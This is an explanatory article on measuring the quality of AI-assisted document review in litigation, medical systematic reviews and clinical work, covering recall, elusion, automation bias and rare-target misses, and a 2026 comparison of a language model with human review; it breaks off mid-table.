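# AI-assisted document review and the quality of decisions in law and medicine

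## What document review is and how its quality is measured

Document review means deciding whether each document or file meets a stated standard. Lawyers do it when court rules oblige their client to hand over evidence, and medical researchers do it when they gather the studies on a treatment. Court staff and clinicians also do it, though they usually don't call it that, when they search a file for the one thing that matters. The files now take more time to read than people have, so people in all these jobs use AI to sort, summarise or judge documents. Assessing the quality of such a review takes a handful of measures, most of which are simple fractions and several of which are easy to misread.

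In a civil case in the United States, one side can serve the other with a request for documents. A legal team with 100,000 emails must then decide whether each one is responsive, meaning that it falls within the request. A miss keeps evidence from the other party, and the lawyers may have to defend their method before a judge. A false alarm takes reading time, perhaps requires a check for privilege (the confidentiality that lets a party withhold its lawyers' advice), and at worst leads the team to hand over something the client could have kept. The rules require a reasonable search in proportion to the case, not a perfect one. Aron Ahmadia and four co-authors set this out in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), an issue of conference papers. Three of the five work at Relativity, which sells review software, so their praise of the technology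 calls for more caution than their definitions do.

In the first stage of a systematic review, a study that tries to collect and weigh all the research on one question, a team might have 12,000 abstracts to screen. The team decides from each abstract whether the study might qualify, and if so, somebody reads the whole article. A miss is much more serious than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes one reading while a miss drops a study from the evidence, possibly for good. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) treat a miss as plausibly ten times as serious as a false alarm, but leave the actual ratio to the people who will depend on the review.

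The doctor's case looks different because she has one patient, with a record of several hundred pages, and no pile of documents to sort. She must decide what to do today, and the record may contain a reason to do something else, such as an old allergy or an abnormal scan that nobody followed up. Missing it can injure the patient. A false alarm usually just takes a few minutes to check, though it can also lead her to withhold a drug that the patient needs.

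### The kinds of tool

The longest-established AI tool for document review is a classifier trained on human decisions. People mark a set of documents as relevant or not, and the software finds patterns of language that go with each mark and uses them to score the unread documents. Lawyers call this technology-assisted review (TAR). In the earlier form, experts mark a training set and a separate control set. They check the model's predictions against the control set and add training documents until the predictions stop improving, and then the software scores the whole collection. Continuous active learning (CAL) has no separate training stage. The model retrains on each new human decision and puts the documents most likely to be relevant next in the queue, so reviewers can stop when relevant documents have become rare.

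A language model can do the same sorting from written instructions. A lawyer describes in a prompt what counts as responsive, much as she would brief a junior colleague, and the model labels each document. The team compares the model's labels on a control set with those of people who coded it without seeing the model's answers, then rewrites the prompt until the two agree well enough. Ahmadia and colleagues treat this as the older two-stage method with a language model as the classifier. William Hamilton, in the same issue, argues that large-scale human review is no longer defensible in most matters, because such a system applies its protocol identically to every document and never tires. But a consistent system can still be wrong. An ambiguous sentence in the prompt can produce the same mistake in every document it affects, whereas the mistakes of a large human team would vary.

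Other tools summarise, recommend or draft, producing, for example, a digest of a patient's record, a suggested diagnosis, or a chronology of who knew what in a commercial dispute. These tools do not give a yes or no for each document, so counting labels cannot measure their quality. For a summary, someone has to check which facts it left out, which it got wrong, and what its reader did as a result. Readers may also trust fluent prose more than its content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of research on clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly.

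People can use any of these tools for triage, in which the machine sorts the documents so that reviewers read some first, some less closely and some not at all.

### Counting what a review finds and misses

Experienced people are poor judges of how much they have found. In a 1985 experiment that Ahmadia and colleagues recount, David Blair and M. E. Maron had legal practitioners run keyword searches on the documents from a real case they knew well. The practitioners believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they were finding about 20%.

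Suppose that 2,000 of the litigation team's 100,000 emails are relevant. The machine flags 6,000 emails, and 1,800 of those are relevant. It has therefore missed 200 relevant emails and flagged 4,200 irrelevant ones.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the machine | 1,800 | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| Discarded | 200 | 93,800 | 94,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

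Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The medical term for recall is sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, 1,800 of 6,000, or 30%, so someone reading the flagged emails opens seven irrelevant ones for every three relevant ones. Richness is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, 2,000 of 100,000, or 2%, and does not depend on how the review goes. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, 200 of 94,000, or about 0.2%.

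Precision usually falls as recall rises. A classifier gives each document a score, and the team chooses the score above which a document is flagged. Lowering this threshold flags some of the 200 missing emails, but also many irrelevant ones.

Elusion is the easiest measure to misread. It is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, whereas recall is the share of relevant documents that the review found, so low elusion can accompany a substantial loss. The litigation team's 200 lost emails were only 0.2% of the discard pile but 10% of the relevant emails. Ahmadia and colleagues give a starker example, in which a review selects 100,000 documents from a collection of a million with 10% richness, and elusion is 5%. The 900,000 discarded documents then include 45,000 relevant ones, so the review has found only 55,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents, and recall is 55%. In general, recall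 equals 1 − (elusion × share of the collection discarded ÷ richness). It helps to compare elusion with richness. Discarding emails at random from the litigation team's collection would give elusion of about 2%, and 0.2% is good only in comparison with that figure.

The figures so far describe only the machine. Suppose that first-pass reviewers, the people (often junior or contract lawyers) who make the first relevance decision, now read the 6,000 flagged emails and wrongly reject 300 of the relevant ones. The other side then receives 1,500 of the 2,000 relevant emails. End-to-end recall, which counts both what the machine missed and what people wrongly rejected, is 75%, compared with 90% for the machine alone.

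A tool may fail to classify some documents. Madeyski and colleagues would count these as flagged, since a person will have to look at them. Some studies leave them out, so their figures do not cover the whole set.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is close to useless here because at 2% richness it depends almost entirely on the irrelevant documents. The machine in the table classified 1,800 relevant and 93,800 irrelevant emails correctly, for an accuracy of 95.6%. A program that rejected every email without opening it would score 98%. It would also have perfect specificity, a common medical measure that gives the share of irrelevant documents correctly rejected.

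This happened in a benchmark of 18 language models on screening for medical reviews, which Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed. In one review, with about 4,500 abstracts, gemma:7b had an accuracy of 96.17% but found none of the 172 relevant studies. Another model, llama3.1:8b, had a lower accuracy, 91.80%, but found 82 of them. Missing the other 90 is still a bad result. These are small models and newer ones have long outperformed them, but accuracy can mislead in the same way for any model.

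One fix is to weight each kind of mistake by how serious it is. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total is 1,720 for gemma:7b and 1,181 for llama3.1:8b, which puts them in the right order. The weight has to be chosen carefully, however. With the same ten-to-one weight, the machine in the table scores 6,200 on the litigation team's emails, and discarding everything scores 20,000. Having people read all 100,000 emails scores 98,000, because 98,000 of the readings would be unnecessary, so it ranks below discarding everything. A team that would still rather read everything than discard everything is implicitly counting a miss as worse than 49 false alarms.

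The simplest protection for someone judging a review is to ask for the four counts inside the table, because every measure in this section except end-to-end recall can be calculated from them. Only seven of the 29 screening papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined reported all four.

### Who says what is relevant

All of this assumes that somebody knows which 2,000 emails are relevant. A review is scored against a reference standard, usually an expert's judgements on a sample of the documents, and the expert can be wrong. Competent reviewers disagree about what the same request covers. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, insist that recall and precision hold only relative to a particular assessor, and that two assessors can disagree without either being unreasonable.

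In the case study that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed, first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert had accepted. If reviewers like these make the final decision, end-to-end recall cannot exceed 66% by the expert's standard, even with flawless software. The choice of expert can also favour one tool over another. If the person who wrote the prompt for one tool reads the request as the expert does, while the people who trained the other read it more broadly, the first tool will look better regardless of the merits of the technology. A difference of a few percentage points between two products therefore means little unless the reader knows whose judgements were used to train or prompt each tool and to score the results.

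### The tool, its user and the outcome

A vendor's claim of 90% recall describes a tool's performance in testing, which may not hold in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers to real users.

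Even where the figure holds, it does not measure the accuracy of the person using the tool. A doctor makes the final decision, and she can overrule good advice or accept bad advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%, compared with no alerts. Nobody could have predicted that increase from the tool's error rate.

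Recall is even further removed from the final outcome. It counts every relevant document equally, so missing a calendar invitation lowers recall as much as missing the email that decides the case. Some courts have recognized this problem. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, a federal case in Illinois, a 2023 validation worksheet called for an estimate of both the number of missed documents and how material they were. In medicine, too, a missed study might overturn a systematic review's conclusion or leave it unchanged, and a patient can do badly after a decision that was correct given everything in the record.

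Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is one reason people can make poor decisions even with good tools. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting wrong machine advice, as when a reviewer marks an email responsive because the software did, though its text plainly concerns something else. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor reads a summary that leaves out an allergy and never opens the record.

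Some definitions of a commission error are narrower. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (May 2026) counts one only when the clinician already has information that contradicts the advice. That seems too strict for document review, where the contradicting information is often on a page the reviewer had open but did not read.

Relying on a machine is not a fault in itself. *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), notes that most research finds clinicians perform better overall with decision support, and that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. An uncorrected machine error is also not always a case of automation bias. If the litigation team planned for nobody to read the 94,000 discarded emails, no reviewer neglected a check, and the 200 relevant emails among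 them were lost when the team adopted that plan.

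## Choosing which decisions to give to the machine

The litigation team lost 200 relevant emails because its plan did not have anyone read the emails the machine discarded. A team can have the machine rank the documents, discard some of them, recommend a label for each, summarise them or make the decision itself. These options are listed roughly in order of how much the reviewer sees, from most to least.

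### Five ways to divide the work

The most cautious arrangement uses the machine only to set the reading order, and people still read everything. Lawyers learn early what their case is about, and a doctor opens the urgent message before the routine ones. But this saves no reading, and the end of the queue contains almost nothing relevant, so teams are tempted to stop early. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) describes technology-assisted review as continuing until people have reviewed most or all of the relevant documents. A team that stops at "most" discards the rest of the queue, including the relevant documents still in it.

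When the machine discards low-scoring documents and people read only the rest, reviewers can't notice if the discarded ones include a whole category of relevant documents. This approach saves money because the litigation team reads 6,000 emails instead of 100,000, but it is hard to know where to stop. According to Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, nobody had tested the existing rules of thumb across a range of recall targets and tasks. They proposed two new rules, based on estimation methods from survey research, and report that these hit a range of targets accurately while cutting costs substantially.

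Cormack and Grossman recommend that the team track the yield, meaning how often reviewers still find a responsive document, and weigh it against the cost of continuing. Animals forage in much the same way. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe explains the rule with a berry picker, who does best to leave a bush once its yield drops below the average for the field. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), he warns that this could be a bad rule for a radiologist looking for metastases. Stopping when the yield drops is more acceptable in a lawsuit, where the rules require only a reasonable search, than in a systematic review.

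The machine can also recommend a label for each document and leave a person to confirm or change it. The reviewer can still open every document, but she always sees it with the machine's answer attached. Teams choose this because confirming is quicker than deciding from scratch, and because a person remains answerable for each decision. Corrections can matter even when they are rare. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study that collected reports of one type of software bug, people reversed only 28 of 544 proposed removals, but without that check the study would have lost more than a tenth of its final 264 reports.

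A reader can't tell from a summary what it leaves out. If each statement links to its source, the reader can check what the summary includes, but the links won't reveal an allergy it omits. However, a doctor wouldn't read several hundred pages before a fifteen-minute appointment anyway, so the fair comparison is with skimming the file. A summary can also bring together facts scattered across many documents, which labelling documents one at a time can't do. Summaries are better suited to decisions that depend on the gist of a file than to those that a single line could change.

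In the most automated arrangement, the machine decides and people check a sample. Reviewers see almost none of the documents, relevant or not. They can estimate how often the machine is wrong, but they can correct only the errors in the sample, unless the estimated error rate is high enough to make them redo the work. This arrangement makes sense when the volume is huge and a single error does little harm or is easy to reverse.

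*TensorBound* used a model for the first filtering of its records. Two people independently examined 600 of the excluded records without seeing the model's decisions and found four wrong exclusions, so 99.3% of the sampled exclusions were correct. At the same error rate, the litigation team would have lost about 630 of its 2,000 relevant emails among the 94,000 it discarded. The study had set out to test whether at least 95% of exclusions were correct. That standard would be useless for a collection like the litigation team's, because a program that rejected every email unopened would meet it.

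A team can let the machine decide the cases with very high or very low scores and have people read the ones in between. This works only if the machine is more accurate on the cases with extreme scores.

### What triage changes for a single document

Triage can affect the decision about an email in four ways. It may remove the email before anyone reads it. If the email remains, the reviewer sees it in a set with a different richness (proportion of relevant documents) from the original collection, which changes what she expects to find. She may have more or less time for it than she would have had without triage. She may also see the machine's answer before forming her own.

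When a reviewer opens an email already marked "responsive: discusses pricing", she decides whether to accept that label instead of working out for herself what the email is about. The label may well help her by pointing to a passage on page nine that she would have skimmed, but it may also lead her to stop looking too soon.

Radiologists have a related problem even without AI. Wolfe reviews evidence that finding one abnormality in an image makes people less likely to report a second one. In an experiment by his group, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 20 of them failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had inserted. A lawyer whose screen highlights the pricing discussion could similarly miss the paragraph about destroying files, although that is an extrapolation from images to text.

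### The chain from machine to reviewer

When the machine discards documents, later reviewers cannot recover the relevant ones among them, and they may miss others. Of the 2,000 relevant emails, the machine passes 1,800 to first-pass reviewers. If they recognise 80% of those, they keep 1,440, so end-to-end recall is 72%, the product of the two stages' recalls (0.90 × 0.80).

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a polemic against the way vendors sell legal search tools, Grossman and Cormack (2021) calculate the recall of a longer chain of steps. Keyword search selects documents with 70% recall, a TAR tool sorts the results with 80%, and reviewers then recognise 75% of the relevant documents they are shown. Each figure sounds respectable, but together they give a recall of 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Grossman and Cormack estimate that the tool alone needs perhaps 85% to 95% recall for the whole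 process to reach 70% to 80%. They complain that vendors quote only the tool's recall and ignore the relevant documents lost in keyword search before it and human review after it. They developed continuous active learning, a rival to some of the methods they attack, so they have a stake in the argument, but the arithmetic holds regardless.

If the same reviewers had read all 100,000 emails and still recognised 80% of the relevant ones, they would have kept 1,600, compared with the 1,440 (72%) they kept with the machine's help. On those assumptions, using the machine means that the other side receives 160 fewer relevant emails and the team reads 94,000 fewer emails. Grossman and Cormack estimate that even an expert who read an entire collection would achieve only about 65% recall and 65% precision when scored against a second expert's judgements.

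Grossman and Cormack also write that methods used in sequence will always yield inferior recall. That holds if the reviewers' recall stays at 80% whatever they are given to read. If triage helps them recognise more of the relevant documents they read, the sequence can match the recall of a full manual review. Here they would need to recognise 1,600 of the 1,800 relevant emails that reach them, or 89%. Whether triage can raise their recall that far depends on how people behave when relevant documents are less rare and on how the time saved is used.

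#### When people and machine fail on the same documents

The 80% in the calculation has to be the reviewers' recall on documents that the machine has already passed. Teams often have only their recall on a random sample of all documents. The two figures agree only if the documents the machine gets wrong are no harder than average for people.

Suppose reviewers would recognise 80% of the 2,000 relevant emails and overlook the other 400. The result then depends on how many of the 200 relevant emails the machine missed are among those 400. The last column shows how many of the 200 missed emails a checker as able as these reviewers would recognise if she read the entire discard pile.

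| Overlap between the failures | Relevant emails kept | End-to-end recall | Lost emails a checker would recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers would have recognised all 200 | 1,400 | 70% | 200 |
| Failures are independent | 1,440 | 72% | 160 |
| Reviewers would have overlooked all 200 | 1,600 | 80% | 0 |

Shared failures therefore raise end-to-end recall, because the machine discards only emails that people would have rejected anyway. They also hide the loss. In the bottom row, the checker reads 94,000 emails, recognises none of the 200 relevant ones in the pile, and reports that the machine missed nothing. A second check adds most when the checker's weaknesses differ from the first reviewer's.

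Two people often miss the same things. In *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010), two observers separately searched the same series of X-ray images of baggage. The share of weapons that both missed was only slightly lower than the share each missed individually, whereas if their errors had been independent, it would have been the product of their two miss rates. The experiment tested pairs of people, so the team still has to measure how often its model and its lawyers overlook the same emails. This requires having people label a sample that includes discarded documents, without showing them the machine's labels.

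#### Who has the final say

Cormack and Grossman call a review filtered if a document counts as responsive only when the machine flags it and a first-pass reviewer then agrees. In an unfiltered review, every document the machine flags counts as responsive.

In an unfiltered review, the litigation team would hand over all 6,000 flagged emails, with 90% recall and 30% precision. In a filtered review, the reviewers keep 1,440 of the 1,800 relevant emails. If they also wrongly accept 5% of the 4,200 irrelevant ones, or 210, the team hands over 1,650 emails, with 72% recall and 87% precision. Neither result is better in itself. The unfiltered review gives the other side 360 more relevant emails, but also nearly 4,000 more irrelevant ones to read. It also exposes the client's private business to the other side, and the team still has to check the emails for privilege.

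Cormack and Grossman point out that the amount of human reading in a review by continuous active learning depends mainly on how many responsive documents there are, while writing a prompt or training a classifier on a fixed sample takes the same amount of work for a collection of any size. Unfiltered review therefore becomes more tempting as collections grow, although running the model over every document costs extra and vendors don't always disclose the price. Unfiltered review also fits the first stage of a systematic review quite well. Someone will read the full article for every abstract that passes, so there is little need for a second person to reject abstracts beforehand.

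Comparing recall from an unfiltered review with recall from a filtered one is not a fair test of the software, because the difference may come entirely from the people in the filtered review. Cormack and Grossman argue that this happened in the Redgrave case study of a language model and an older TAR tool.

### When relevant documents are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect ("prevalence" is their word for richness). It matters for triage because sorting the emails creates one pile much richer than the original collection and another much poorer. Richness was 2% in the litigation team's original collection, but it is 30% in the flagged pile and about 0.2% in the discard pile, which quality checkers sample.

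Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare in 2005. Their volunteers looked for tools among semi-transparent objects on a noisy background, and each picture stayed on the screen until they answered. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the lower rate, twelve people each had to search 2,000 pictures to see 20 tools. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* repeated the comparison with a search for guns and knives in realistic X-ray images of bags, and misses rose from 18% to 40%.

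One explanation is that people see the target but press "absent" out of habit. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gave half of their 20 participants a key for reversing their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. This suggests that the effect came mostly from responding too quickly, and so should matter little to a lawyer who spends a minute on each document. But later experiments with realistic baggage found that people kept missing rare weapons even when they could call a bag back.

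The most relevant evidence for professionals comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a hospital practice over nine months, so that about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. Prevalence was not the only difference, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation ought to have been higher in the clinic, which would have narrowed the gap.

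Rarity seems to reduce people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to recognize one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from other things did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower. In eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looked at fewer objects and answered "absent" sooner as targets became rarer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

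If a higher share of relevant emails mainly makes reviewers more willing to call an email relevant, they should recognise more of the relevant emails in the flagged pile but also wrongly accept more of the others. The mammography results point that way, with false alarm rates of 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance.

The possible gain in the chain calculation is large. If the litigation team's reviewers behaved like the radiologists, they would recognise 70% of relevant emails in the original collection and 88% in the flagged pile. Reading everything would then give 70% recall, while reading only what the machine flagged would give 0.90 × 0.88, or 79%. Triage would improve the review even though the machine missed 200 relevant emails. These numbers are only an illustration, because the flagged pile has 30% richness and the laboratory session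 had 50%.

The effect should do most harm in the discard pile. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a smartphone game in which players search airport luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The comparison with a discard pile is loose, because the players were also finding plenty of items that appeared more often. But even a 40% miss rate, like that in the baggage experiment, would distort a quality check. Checkers would find signs of 120 lost emails instead of 200, and the team would estimate the machine's recall at 94% instead of 90%.

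None of these experiments used documents. The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and single letters. Their analysis gives a reason for caution in applying the results to document review, because the shift towards "absent" was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which document reviewers seldom do. In related experiments where people sorted items into categories without such feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people widened the category to include borderline cases. Document review involves both kinds of task, since a reviewer has to find the telling sentence and then judge whether it meets the standard. Someone checking discarded documents might therefore overlook a telling sentence in one and later mark a harmless email as relevant because relevant documents have been so rare.

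Mixing the sampled discards with flagged documents, so that the checker cannot tell which are which, should limit both problems, though the evidence is indirect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, and only one raised detection of rare targets: inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the rare ones. It also produced more false alarms.

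### What happens to the time saved

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes, a relationship called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Triage can give reviewers more or less time for each document. If only 6,000 emails are left, a supervisor may let reviewers spend longer on each. She may instead double the daily quota because every email now comes with a recommended label. Researchers have also tested time pressure together with machine advice in an experiment with pathologists.

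The hopeful argument is that reviewers can use the time they save to read the hard documents more closely. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 100,000 emails takes about 833 hours, and reviewing 6,000 takes 50. If the team spends a tenth of the saved time on closer reading, it has 78 extra hours, or nearly eight more minutes for each of the 600 most difficult emails.

Extra time alone may not help much, though. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people had been answering about a quarter of a second faster before a miss than before a success, which suggests that slowing down would help. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* tested this by showing a warning whenever people answered "absent" too quickly. They took about 0.7 seconds longer but still missed 40% of the weapons, perhaps because they waited longer before pressing the key without looking any longer.

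The best way to prevent a miss depends on why it happens. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) separates misses that happen by chance from misses that some property of the item causes and that would probably recur on a second look. According to *Errors in visual search*, more time and attention may be the only way to reduce chance misses, whereas drawing people's attention to hard-to-see targets somewhat reduced the repeatable kind. The same distinction makes sense for documents. A tired reviewer who skims past the key sentence may well catch it on a slower reading. A reviewer who doesn't know that "Bluebird" was the code name for the disputed merger will miss the relevance of an email that uses the name however long she looks, and a short conversation with someone who knows the case would help her more than extra time with the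 email. More time also doesn't help a reviewer who has understood the request differently from the expert.

The reinvestment argument works only if the time the machine saves stays in the review. A client may want a lower bill, and a hospital may fill the doctor's free minutes with another patient. The team also needs a way to find the hard documents. The machine's uncertainty is the obvious guide, but reviewers who follow it will give no extra attention to an email the machine has confidently misjudged, and they won't see one it has discarded. Finally, reviewers have to use the extra time on mistakes that closer reading can fix.

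Finally, reviewers must improve enough to make up for the relevant emails that the machine discarded. Reviewers who would have recognised 80% of the relevant emails in the whole collection must recognise 89% of those in the flagged pile, which means cutting their miss rate almost in half. Before committing, a team can test this by giving comparable random samples of flagged emails to reviewers working at the old pace and at the new, slower one. It can then score both groups against the same expert's judgements. If the slower readers do no better, the extra hours would be better spent reading some of the emails that the machine discarded.

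## Finding the relevant documents in a lawsuit

A first-pass review in an American lawsuit follows much the same steps whichever tool sorts the documents. The tools differ in how much people must read and in whether a person or the machine makes the final decision on each document. Most of the argument over a widely advertised 2026 test of a language model is about who made that decision.

### From collection to production

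The team begins by choosing the custodians, meaning the people whose mailboxes and files it will copy, and the shared systems and dates to cover. Later steps can't recover an email from a mailbox that nobody copied, and a recall figure calculated on the collected documents won't show that it is missing. The receiving party can sometimes detect such gaps. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by Douglas Forrest on the site of ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, suggests using AI to search the documents received for people who sent relevant emails but aren't on the custodian list, and for mentions of reports that nobody handed over. Forrest advises plaintiffs, who are often the receiving party.

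Teams then usually narrow the collection with search terms, because reviewing every document costs money. The search misses relevant documents that contain none of the terms. In the ACEDS article, Forrest calls 50% recall a generous estimate for this step. Opposing parties sometimes argue that AI has made it cheap enough to search everything. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a federal court in northern California nevertheless let LinkedIn apply search terms first and a language model afterwards in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. The law firm welcomes the ruling as a win for the defence. A team that works in this order should say so when it reports recall.

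Senior lawyers write the review instructions, or protocol, which can run from a few pages to several dozen. They rarely get it right the first time. In one project described on Conventus Law, teams revised the protocol almost daily for the first two to four weeks as they found unexpected facts in the documents. A document coded in the first week may therefore have faced a different standard from one coded in the fourth. Unless somebody rechecks it, the old decision stays in the production and in the software's training data.

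The team then trains or prompts the tool and chooses a cut-off, a process that differs for each kind of tool. People then read some or all of the flagged documents, at least to look for privileged ones. Finally, the team hands over the responsive documents that it has no right to withhold, usually with their "family members", such as the email that a responsive spreadsheet was attached to.

Until recently, it was legally unclear whether anyone must also check the flagged documents for responsiveness. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) noted that no authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI for these decisions, and predicted that cautious clients would keep people in charge of them. The *Schulte* ruling came less than six months later. Peck (2026), who as a judge issued the first opinion approving TAR, in 2012, calls it the first federal decision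 to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. He adds that the plaintiffs didn't challenge this use and the court didn't question it, so the ruling is weaker support than a contested one would be.

### How each tool reaches a decision

Continuous active learning starts from a few known examples. The software turns every document into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and learns weights for those numbers that separate the responsive examples from the rest. It uses the weights to score the unread documents and gives the highest-scoring ones to reviewers. If a reviewer marks an email about rebates as responsive, other emails with similar language move up the queue, and if she then rejects several of those, the rest move down. The version that Cormack and Grossman ran on the Redgrave data retrains after every decision, while other versions retrain after a batch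 of decisions.

In ordinary CAL, the score determines only whether and when a reviewer sees a document. The reviewer decides whether it is responsive. Choosing a cut-off therefore means choosing when to stop reading, typically when the share of responsive documents in the queue has dropped substantially. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive email, it is left out of the production, and the model also learns to rank similar emails lower.

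Scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL) uses the same loop, but people read only a sample of the documents. The software takes a batch from the top of its ranking, and people label a random part of it. Each labelled document represents several unlabelled ones, so if reviewers label 20 documents from a batch of 200 and find 5 responsive, the software estimates that the batch contains 50 responsive documents. Adding up these estimates gives a rough count of the responsive documents in the whole collection and of those above any given score.

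The team can use these estimates to draw a gain curve, which plots the number of responsive documents found against the number flagged, starting from the top of the ranking. The curve is steep at first and flattens as responsive documents run out. A team that wants 85% recall sets the cut-off so that an estimated 85% of the responsive documents score above it. It could instead set the cut-off where recall equals precision, which happens when the number of flagged documents equals the number of responsive ones. But the estimates come from the first-pass reviewers' labels, so "85% recall" here means 85% of the documents those reviewers would call responsive, and the expert might disagree with them.

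A prompted language model reads each document along with the lawyer's written criteria and assigns a grade, rather than learning from a stream of labels. The tool in EDRM's *Case Study* uses four grades: not relevant, borderline, relevant and very relevant. Relativity, which sells the tool, advises teams to start with about 50 documents when testing and rewriting the prompt and to expect to review 200 to 500 in all, ideally with the same expert judging every round. In the project described on Conventus Law, rewriting the prompt took 11.5 hours.

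The cut-off with such a tool falls between two grades, so the team has only a few options. It can include borderline documents for a subtle question and leave them out for a simple one. Cormack and Grossman object that the tool in the Redgrave study had only two usable cut-offs and offered no principled way to choose between them. A handful of grades does allow less adjustment than a continuous score, but a team with a sample labelled by an expert can still measure recall and precision at both cut-offs and pick the one that suits the case. The team has to pay for that sample, whereas S-CAL produces its estimates as part of the training.

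### Earlier comparisons of people and software

In Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment, lawyers using keyword searches greatly overestimated how many of the relevant documents they had found. The result undermined confidence in keyword searching, but it did not show whether lawyers who read every document would do much better.

In 2010, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot studied a completed review for the US Department of Justice on which 225 attorneys had worked. They had two new teams judge documents from that review again. Researchers measure agreement between two reviews by overlap, the number of documents that both call responsive divided by the number that at least one does. According to the figures that Cormack and Grossman reproduce, the original review had an overlap of 0.163 with one new team and 0.158 with the other, so both sides agreed on only about one in six of the documents that either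 called responsive. Roitblat and colleagues also tested two automated systems and concluded that they were no less accurate than a team of people. That is a low standard when teams of people agree this little, but the study made it hard to treat manual review as the gold standard.

In 2011 Grossman and Cormack argued that technology-assisted review (TAR) can beat exhaustive manual review on both recall and precision. Their evidence came from a 2009 evaluation on 569,034 emails, in which responsive documents made up 0.3% to 1.5% of the collection, depending on the request. The results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. Their claim covered only the best-run processes, so other products sold as TAR may not perform as well. Peck approved the method in an opinion a year later.

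### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, by Robert Keeling and three co-authors. They ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from the files of the drug maker Mallinckrodt, held in a public archive on the opioid industry. The request was hard because, as Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR*, a responsive document had to show someone following, breaking or recklessly ignoring the US rules that govern drug marketing and controlled substances, not just mention opioids or sales.

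The first review was a managed review, in which a supervised team of contract lawyers reads the documents. A CAL tool, Relativity Active Learning, set the order, and the reviewers coded 34,409 documents. They later coded the remaining 10,595 so that every document had a first-pass label. Cimplifi, which supplied the team, states in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study. This removes a common problem with such trials, which is that people work more carefully when they know someone is measuring them.

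In the second review, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR for Review, Relativity's language-model tool, which then labelled every document. A subject-matter expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's answers. He found 73 responsive, an estimated richness of 7.3%. The table shows the tool's results measured against his judgements, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of true values that fits the sample reasonably well) in brackets.

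| | Language model | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
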